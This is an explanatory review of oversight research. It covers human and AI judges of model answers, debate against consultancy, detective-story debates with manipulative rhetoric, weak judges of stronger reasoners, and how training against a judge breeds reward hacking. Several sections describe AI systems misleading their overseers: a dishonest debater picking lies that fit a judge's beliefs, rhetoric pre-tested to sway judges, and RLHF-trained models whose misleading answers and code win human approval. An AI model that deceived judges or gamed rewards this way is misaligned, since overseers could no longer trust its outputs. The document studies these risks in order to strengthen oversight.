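People who judge an AI system often know what it answered and expect it to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether these judges can still catch its mistakes. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give that evidence more weight.

In the researchers' first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person made a guess, talked to a GPT-3.5 model and then answered again. The researchers had told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and had picked the questions so that its own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Half of the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers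 before the conversation.

People's accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. People who had read arguments for both answers reached 73% and the others reached 69%, but the arguments did not significantly affect how much people improved.

For oversight, the cases where the model was wrong matter most. Each of the 192 people had one such case, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. Someone who always trusted the model would have scored higher overall but caught none of its errors. People who had read both arguments did better in these cases than people who hadn't, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the person got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. A model that made consistent mistakes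 would give people fewer such chances.

The second study gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also received a list GPT-4 had written of points to look up. For example, one question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the list suggested looking up the exact meaning of *klaku*, the word for crying in one of the translations.

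The lists of suggestions didn't help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. After roughly 16 hours of research each, participants did about as well as someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without checking.

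People also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, and even when they earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but part of it could be because a question that misleads a language model may also mislead a person who searches the web. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%.

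Neither study tested a full debate. When Recchia and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested debate with people whose gaps in knowledge could not be filled by showing them a withheld text. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, on ten scientific and technical topics such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Each person first chose between a true and a false general statement about a topic, for instance about whether anyone has built aircraft that fly reliably at or above the speed of sound. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people who had chosen correctly and incorrectly.

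The person then chose between two more specific statements. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and gave up when supersonic passenger flight proved unworkable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements in three rounds of at most 100 words each. One cited Concorde, which began passenger service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." After reading the debate, the person chose again.

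In the consultancy experiment, one copy of Claude defended one of the two statements, and the person could ask it questions. A third experiment tested whether the effect of a debate carries over to related questions. People read a debate on one question, then answered a different question on the same topic, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

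| Experiment | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 58% → 68% |
| Debate, then a different question (89) | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 | 53% → 57% |
| Consultancy (80) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 57% → 73% |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower, but this doesn't explain the whole result. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 35% switched, compared with 11% of the 38 who began with the right answer. In consultancy, 41% of those who began wrong switched, as did 44% of those who began right, so people changed their minds often, but those who began wrong were no more likely to do so. People in the consultancy group also became much more confident.

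The final scores for debate and consultancy are harder to tell apart. With groups this small, a gap of 9 percentage points would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the two methods worked equally well.

The evidence that people can apply what they learned to related questions is weaker. Accuracy on the related question was not significantly above 50% (confidence interval 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues point out that people scored almost the same on the debated question and the related one. But the confidence interval for the difference ran from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the result is consistent with both full transfer and hardly any.

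### What 57.6% is worth

After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges (58%) chose the true statement, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, so the study shows that debate improved people's answers but doesn't clearly show that they did better than chance. Pooling these judges with the people who read debates before a group discussion gives a slightly higher accuracy of 61.3%.

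These numbers are far below the 88% in the hidden-text experiment. This may be because the judges of the science debates had no verified quotations, but the people and the models were also different, so we can't be sure. When one debater said that Concorde carried passengers and the other said that no such aircraft worked, the judges had to decide whom to believe, because the researchers had asked them not to look anything up.

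Judges' earlier beliefs also mattered a great deal. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among those who had started with the true general belief, and from 20% to 44% among those who had started with the false one, which still left most of the second group wrong. Carro and colleagues assigned the false statements to the debaters. A dishonest reasoner who could choose what to lie about would do better with claims that fit what the judge already believes, so even a much higher average accuracy would not amount to soundness.

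A majority vote can be more accurate than a single judge, but it helps less when people make the same mistakes, as readers of the same debate probably do. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes.

| Way of combining votes | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
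| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements are significant, but the two methods differ by only two groups out of 72, so there is little reason to prefer weighting.

Discussing a debate with other judges didn't make people more accurate. In another experiment, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it for up to ten minutes. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, although this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. After the discussion, their accuracy was 62.2%, while their average confidence had risen from 66% to 71%. When each person instead discussed the debate with two language models, accuracy ended at 57.1%, which was not significantly higher than at the start.

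Confidence before any discussion was more informative. Pooled judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 28% of the judgements. An overseer who accepted only those judgements would have no verdict on most questions and would be wrong on a quarter of the rest.

### The same debates with models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. Most of the models probably knew the relevant facts from their training data and did well before reading anything. To create judges that started out wrong, the researchers assigned the models beliefs about the general topic, half of which were false.

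| Judge | No assigned belief, before → after | Assigned beliefs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

Without assigned beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 didn't benefit because its ability was too close to the debaters', and that the small models were too weak to assess the arguments. This would fit a pattern that Kenton and colleagues found.

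The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgements through debate, with weaker models, which don't. That fairly describes how much each group improved, but it could suggest that people were the better judges. All five models in the table ended with between 79% and 96% accuracy when nobody told them what to believe, while people ended at 57.6%. A judge who already knows the answer has little to gain from hearing an argument and can be misled by it.

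Assigning beliefs makes the comparison fairer but the results harder to interpret. The researchers told each model to answer from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have found the true side unconvincing, or it may just have been following the first instruction. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate slightly strengthened the assigned beliefs. Accuracy went from 91% to 93% for judges with true beliefs and from 13% to 8% for those with false ones.

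When copies of the same model discussed a case, they tended to move toward the majority's answer rather than the correct one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the panels' accuracy dropped from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven copies that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong answer 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. It isn't clear whether mixing models or mixing personas made the difference.

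### Detective stories with altered rhetoric

In all of these debates, both sides argued under the same instructions. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) changed the style of only one side. They had language models debate four detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and neither could invent evidence. The judge read the debate but not the story.

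In one story, a necklace disappears from a bed during a party. The thief is a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, but suspicion also falls on a colonel whose baggy suit has large pockets. Liu and colleagues wrote an ordinary debate for each story and then rewrote one side's later speeches using one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which keeps returning to the facts from the opening speech
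- fallacies, such as offering a false choice between two options
- jargon, which makes the argument sound more expert
- verbosity, which adds length and an extra supporting reason

They applied each technique sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the side accusing the innocent suspect. This produced 64 altered debates and 4 ordinary ones, and each of 369 people judged one debate. Because both sides received the same treatment, the researchers could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right. They fitted the equation

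log-odds of choosing side A = α + βX

where side A speaks first, and X is 1 if they altered side A, −1 if they altered side B and 0 if they altered neither. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. In percentages, people would choose side A 69.3% of the time when it had the altered style and 52.0% of the time when its opponent did. Half of that difference is the average shift towards the altered side, 8.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

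The equation assumes that altering either side has an equal and opposite effect on the log-odds, but the raw numbers don't fit that assumption well. People chose side A 70.8% of the time in the ordinary debates, 66.9% when side A was altered and 49.7% when side B was altered. The altered style therefore seems to have helped side B, the second speaker, a lot and side A not at all. But only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so this pattern may be due to chance.

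Liu and colleagues also screened the altered debates by first showing each one to six language models. They kept a debate only if it moved at least one model towards the altered side and none away from it, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model, and a typical wordy or jargon-filled speech might have a smaller effect. But a dishonest reasoner could run the same kind of test before choosing what to say to a person.

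No technique had a significant effect by itself. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and all four confidence intervals included zero. The study is evidence that these techniques work as a group, but not that any particular one works or that one works better than another.

Few judges noticed the manipulation. In the altered debates, 55% reported seeing some bias, but so did 49% in the ordinary ones. Only 30% correctly named the altered side. Judges who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, but they were no better at identifying which side was wrong. Knowing that a speech is manipulative doesn't tell a judge whether its conclusion is false, because an honest debater can use the same tricks.

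Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when he spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in the stories about the necklace and a missing quarterback. Among people who explained their choices, accuracy was 66% and 72% on those two stories, compared with 51% and 29% on the others. Four stories are too few to separate the effect of speaking order from how hard each case was.

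### Better on average and still open to rhetoric

Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared different versions of a debate about the same evidence. Their results are compatible, because a judge can learn something true from a debate and still be susceptible to the side with the more effective style.

The studies differ in how well people did when nobody had altered the rhetoric. In the four ordinary detective debates, people identified the culprit only about 51% of the time. These cases were meant to be hard, because the innocent suspects were the ones earlier readers had suspected most. The debaters also had to use the same facts and could disagree only about how to interpret them. In the science debates, the honest side could mention things the judge had never heard of, such as Concorde's passenger service. Carro and colleagues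 suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the high scores in the hidden-text experiments also fit that explanation.

Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy in one study but not in the other. The most confident judges of the science debates were right 75% of the time, but those of the detective debates were right less than half the time. An overseer would need to know which kind of question she was dealing with before relying on judges' confidence.

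Nobody has yet measured both effects on the same questions. If they were additive, accuracy would fall from 57.6% to 49.0% when only the dishonest debater used the altered style, and rise to 66.2% when only the honest debater used it.

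## Weaker language models as judges of stronger ones

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments. With a language model as the judge, researchers can run thousands of debates and choose how much weaker the judge is than the reasoners. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study used 128 questions from each of nine collections and about five million calls to language models. The reasoners were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from Gemma, which has 7 billion parameters, to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

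On the three collections where judges couldn't read the article containing the answer, debate helped them do better than they did alone, but not better than they did with the article. On the other six, where a weaker judge lacked only skill, debate gave little or no benefit to judges that were weaker than the debaters but not too weak.

Debate beat consultancy on all nine collections, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy easy to beat. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its own answer, the judge was equally likely to believe it whether the answer was right or wrong. They also tried open debate, where a second model opposed whatever answer the first one chose. With this opponent, the judge sided with the first model a little less often when it was right and much less often when it was wrong.

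Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judge models were poorly prepared, because language models are trained far more on answering questions than on judging debates.

### Five pairs of models

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate with judges that could see the whole problem and the whole answer, the setting where debate had helped least. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A program counted as correct if it passed a set of hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if every cell was right.

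The reasoner first wrote an answer. In open consultancy, it then defended the answer in two speeches. In debate, a second copy of the same model acted as the critic: it read the answer, decided whether it agreed, and argued for its view while the reasoner argued for the answer. The judge then accepted or rejected the answer.

| Reasoner and critic | Judge | Task | Reasoner solves alone | Judge solves alone | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
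|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two differences are not. Elasky and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to judges accepting fewer wrong answers. The published percentages for the puzzles convert into these counts:

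| Judge | Error | Judge sees only the answer | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Wrong answers accepted (of 45) | 16 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Right answers rejected (of 75) | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.5 | Wrong answers accepted (of 47) | 19 | 33 | 22 |
| Opus 4.5 | Right answers rejected (of 72) | 25 | 3 | 1 |

When they heard only the reasoner's side, both judges accepted more of the right answers and more of the wrong ones. Adding a critic led them to reject many of the wrong answers they had accepted, but almost none of the right answers that the reasoner had persuaded them to accept.

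Comparing debate with consultancy makes debate look more helpful to Opus 4.5 than it was. This judge accepted 22 wrong answers after a debate and 19 when it saw the answer without any arguments. Debate raised its macro-F1 over judging alone because the judge rejected fewer right answers, but an overseer who mainly wants to avoid false acceptances would have gained nothing from debate. Even with a critic's help, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 22% of the wrong answers and Opus 4.5 accepted 47%.

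### What the critic has to add

Models are often better at checking answers than at producing them. This was true of the reasoner in all five pairs, but debate helped in only three, so the reasoner's advantage at checking can't explain the difference. Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in those three pairs but not in the other two.

First, the critic must classify answers as right or wrong better than the judge does alone. Second, the judge must test the critic's objection instead of just summarizing it. To measure the second, the researchers had a Claude Opus model read samples of the judges' verdicts and record whether each judge had done its own work, such as tracing a program on an input. The critic's lead in this table is calculated from the published error rates.

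| Judge | Critic's lead in macro-F1 over the judge alone | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +16 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | +12 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | −6 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1 point | 67% → 53% |

The two judges at the bottom checked less when they had a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell to 16% when it saw only the critic's opening message. No person verified the Claude model's classifications, so the exact rates are uncertain, but small classification errors can't explain a drop from 82% to 31%.

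In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge ended up scoring within 3 points of the critic, in effect taking on the critic's accuracy and its blind spots. The Opus critic agreed with 24 of the 47 wrong puzzle answers, perhaps because it was a copy of the model that wrote them. The critics were free to argue for their own conclusions and were not rewarded for misleading the judge, so these results show how much a weak judge can gain from a critic that is trying to be right.

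Elasky and colleagues got better evidence for the first condition by keeping the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B and changing only the judge. They replaced the judge with another copy of Qwen3.5-122B, and they also tried a simpler prompt than the original, which had told the judge to distrust the reasoner's defence and work through an example before ruling.

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
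|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points |

The gap narrowed because the judge got better at assessing answers without a critic, while the scores after debate hardly changed. The last difference is not significant. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that had made the smaller judge rate correct programs too harshly. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for that pair. But the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because that model then returned more verdicts in a format the software couldn't read.

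The gain also doesn't seem to come from giving the judge more text. When two consultants independently answered a problem and defended their answers, Qwen3.5-35B did not do significantly better than with one consultant, and Qwen3-4B did worse.

### A tree that cannot exist

One of the programming problems involves trees, which are branching structures like a company's organization chart. A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it. Given two numbers, n and s, the program must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists.

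The smallest possible total comes from putting every other node directly below the top one. The top node's subtree then has size n and each of the other n − 1 has size 1, so the total is

n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

With three nodes, the smallest total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The reasoner's program rejected a request only if the total, s, was less than the number of nodes, n. It would therefore try to build a three-node tree with a total of 3, which is impossible.

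When Qwen3.5-35B judged this program without a critic, it traced the three examples in the problem statement and one trivial two-node case. The program handled all of them, so the judge accepted it, but it passed only 4 of the 10 hidden tests.

In the debate, the critic objected that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge derived the bound itself, traced the program with n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the resulting tree had a total of 5, and rejected the program.

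As with the lift program, a single failing input was enough to show that the program didn't always work. The critic turned a coarse claim that the judge couldn't settle into a fine claim that it could check with a few lines of arithmetic. Elasky and colleagues say in their summary that the judge did not need to become an expert in competitive programming.

A critic's objection can help the judge even if the critic later drops it. In one puzzle, the reasoner described its answer as four copies of the input grid, some flipped. During consultancy, the judge, Opus 4.5, checked only cells that the reasoner had already checked, and accepted a grid with 165 wrong cells. During the debate, the critic objected that the input appeared more than once in the answer, then dropped the objection. The judge returned to it, found that the input appeared only once in each of the puzzle's five examples, and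 rejected the answer.

### A correct objection that the judge ignored

The gpt-oss pair had an even easier objection to check. The problem concerned blocking points on a grid, and the correct output for n = 0 was 1. The reasoner's program set m to 1, doubled it while it was less than n, and then printed 4 × m. With n = 0 the doubling never starts, so the program prints 4.

The critic pointed to this case in its last speech. It wrongly said that the program would print 0, but it was right that the program fails. The judge could have confirmed the failure by reading three lines of code. Instead, it claimed in a table that the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1, though no such rule existed. The judge then dismissed the critic's objection and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

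This verdict looks like a check because its table has a row for the disputed input. It could easily reassure an overseer who reads only the judge's explanation, since she would have to compare the table with the program to find the mistake.

Judges can also invent faults. In another debate, the reasoner and critic agreed that a program was correct, and it passed all ten hidden tests. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, had been told to construct its own counterexample. It rejected the program, claiming that one line would overwrite the last item in a list, but the line just above prevented this. Critics made similar mistakes. They objected to a correct program in 3% to 11% of their code verdicts, and to a correct grid in fewer than 2% of their puzzle verdicts.

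### Why one message was enough

Elasky and colleagues also tested judges that saw only the answer and the critic's opening message. In the three pairs where debate helped, these verdicts matched those after a full debate 94–99% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash made 10 mistakes on the 120 puzzles after full debates and 11 after reading only the opening. The opening-only version cost about $0.13 per puzzle, compared with about $0.49 for a full debate. Kenton and colleagues had likewise found that the number of turns made little difference.

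In the prime-counting debate, Alice and Bob needed several rounds to narrow their dispute to a single number that the judge could check. In the tree problem, the critic's opening was already small enough to check, so further rounds weren't needed to narrow the dispute. Longer arguments, or judges who need more help, might still require several rounds.

The later speeches also gave little new information. The debaters could not change sides, and some critics repeated themselves. In one puzzle, the critic claimed that a cell in the reasoner's grid contained a 7, a colour the puzzle never uses. The reasoner quoted the row, which had a 6 there, but the critic repeated its claim. Training might teach models to use rebuttals better, but this experiment did not train them.

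### How far five pairs can be trusted

There are ten ways to choose three pairs out of five, so a measure that had nothing to do with debate would rank the three successful pairs above the other two one time in ten. Elasky and colleagues also considered the judge's raw ability and the gap between solving and checking, but neither separated the successful pairs from the other two. If they had tried three unrelated measures, the chance that at least one would have separated the pairs by luck is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

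The two conditions also held together or failed together in every pair, so the study can't show whether both are needed or one would be enough. The three pairs that gained from debate were also the most capable, and they included both puzzle pairs but only one of the three code pairs. General ability or the type of task could therefore explain the gains about as well as the two conditions do. The experiment with a stronger judge supports the idea that the critic's lead matters, but it used only one family of models.

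For the two pairs that didn't gain, the study was too small to rule out an improvement of 3 to 5 points. Before anyone uses a critic on a new kind of task, Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether it beats the judge on a small set of answers whose correctness is known. They also recommend reading some verdicts to see whether the judge really checks what the critic says. Such a set of answers may not exist for a claim whose truth nobody can establish.

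### Stronger reasoners make more convincing mistakes

The critic's lead depends partly on how well the judge does alone. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this for many more pairs of models in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 language models answer 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then had each model judge answers from all 15. The judges saw the reasoning in each answer, but not the correct answer or any further arguments.

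Judges accepted most right answers on easy questions and fewer on hard ones, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they rejected. Judges tended to solve the question themselves and compare results. In 39.1% of the cases where a judge rejected a right answer to a hard question, it had made a mistake in its own solution.

The reasoner's strength mainly affected whether judges caught errors. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only questions that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the difference isn't due to the stronger model failing only on harder questions. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, while strong models were more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking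 a case, and then reason consistently from it.

Here is what that difference means for someone who keeps only the answers the judge accepts. Suppose a reasoner is right half the time and the judge accepts 95% of its right answers. The odds that an accepted answer is right are then

0.95 / (1 − share of wrong answers rejected)

If the judge rejects 68% of the wrong answers, about 75% of the answers it accepts are right. If it rejects 17%, only about 53% are right, so the same judge's approval is almost no evidence that the stronger reasoner's answer is right.

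A weak reasoner with a good judge can come close to a stronger one in accuracy. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the answers that GPT-4o accepted, the difference shrank to 2.5 points.

Stronger judges helped most on questions of medium difficulty, where judges that solved more questions also gave more accurate verdicts. On hard mathematics questions, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, with right and wrong answers weighted equally, and judges that solved more questions were only slightly more accurate. On hard verbal reasoning questions, judges did worse than chance.

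Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters for other models' answers. The two judges' results were most similar on the easiest questions, on the hardest ones, and with the strongest reasoners. Filtering with either judge raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points or less in these cases, so the similarity doesn't show that a weak judge is good enough. The easiest questions leave little room for improvement, since even a perfect judge can add only 5 points if 95% of the answers are already right. On the hardest questions, neither judge could tell right answers from wrong ones very well, and with strong reasoners both missed most of the errors.

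The models in this study are now old. Newer judges would catch more of these mistakes, but newer reasoners would also make fewer obvious ones. An overseer needs to know how well the judge performs on the reasoner she has, because the judge will probably do worse than it did with weaker reasoners.

### Verdicts with no short test

All of these studies need a way to determine who was right, and this can fail even for code. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and colleagues on a popular set of programming tasks, after a debate, judges accepted 90% of the answers marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers attributed this to faulty marking. One task asked for a series of every day from a start date to an end date, including both. January 1 to January 10 is 10 days, but the test required 9. An automated review found possible faults in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

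An overall verdict such as "this is a good research plan" does not rest on a test that could be repaired. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models predict such verdicts in AI safety research. A Claude model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

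Before the discussions, other researchers agreed with a given preference only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the clearest cases, where one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart. This left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, while none of the other 18 models did significantly better than chance.

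The 77% figure for human agreement is an estimate. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal at random from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher, and compared them. On the 50 pairs where the same researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures are for pairs chosen for being clear, so people would probably agree less about an ordinary pair.

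With only 92 pairs, even a score of 60% is weak evidence of skill. If 19 models guessed independently, at least one would reach 60% in roughly four or five out of ten such experiments. Fable 5's result may reflect more than luck, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored one proposal at a time.

The models also had biases unrelated to quality. Some changed their stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. They also paid too much attention to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions. Its overall score implies that it agreed with them on only about 4 of the other 18.

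Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, both scored near chance. Models that excel at tasks with a clear result can evidently still be poor at predicting these verdicts.

It's less clear that the models are poor at judging research. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better results, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could sometimes have been right. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. The ten-minute figure matches the schedule, which gave each researcher 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them.

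In the recorded discussions, about a third of the researchers' disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, found its wording confusing or didn't know about earlier work. A critic could settle many of these by pointing to a sentence or a paper. Another 44% arose because the researchers expected different experimental results, or gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. A critic can raise those points too, but the judge can't check them the way it could check the program by running it with n = 3 and s = 3.

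## Training a model against a weaker judge

In most experiments so far, the judge's verdicts had no effect on the reasoner. But developers also use such verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and training adjusts the model to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. Training reinforces a wrong answer that fooled the judge as much as a right answer with the same score.

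### How a 5% error grows

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gets 600 right, and the other 400 are too hard for it. The judge accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, so she accepts 620 answers, of which 97% are right. The 20 wrong answers she accepts share a style she finds convincing. On the hard questions, the model earns a reward only when it writes in that style, so training makes the style more common. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds that a wrong answer is written in that style.

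| Rounds of training | Wrong answers accepted (of 400) | False acceptance rate | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5% | 97% |
| 2 | 70 | 17% | 90% |
| 4 | 183 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | 308 | 77% | 66% |
| 10 | 393 | 98% | 60% |

The judge is just as careful after ten rounds as she was at the start. She still rejects every wrong answer in any other style, but the model now rarely writes wrong answers in those styles.

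In this example, the model still gets 600 questions right. If the judge also rejected one right answer in ten, the convincing style would receive more reward than honest work even on questions the model could solve, and the model's accuracy could fall too.

A 5% error rate depends on both the judge and the answers she happened to receive. Soundness would still hold after training, because it covers every reasoner. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and judge hacking when those flaws are a judge's mistakes.

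### Answers that people approve of

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model better at misleading people.

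The researchers trained one model to answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They tried two reward models for it, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences when comparing chatbots. A second model wrote programs, and its reward depended on whether they passed the two simplest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this rule because student judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

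People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the stories, 35 people had three minutes per question and could look at the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run the code.

| Task and source of reward | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
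| Stories, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. The students who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's, so lack of effort doesn't explain the higher approval. These programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests a student thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

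*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the training code cut each story to a few hundred words. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. A model trained this way can learn only to make its answers sound correct.

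They repeated the experiment with general preferences, using a newer model, the full stories and some reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. About a third of the programming model's problems had also been cut short, but they did not retrain that model or repeat the human study.

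Wen's team said they left the information out deliberately, because real judges often have no time to read long sources. The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model when it is trained on a reward that can't depend on the truth. They are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has an effect of this size, since a normal reward model's scores depend at least partly on whether the answer is right.

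### A judge that learns from its mistakes

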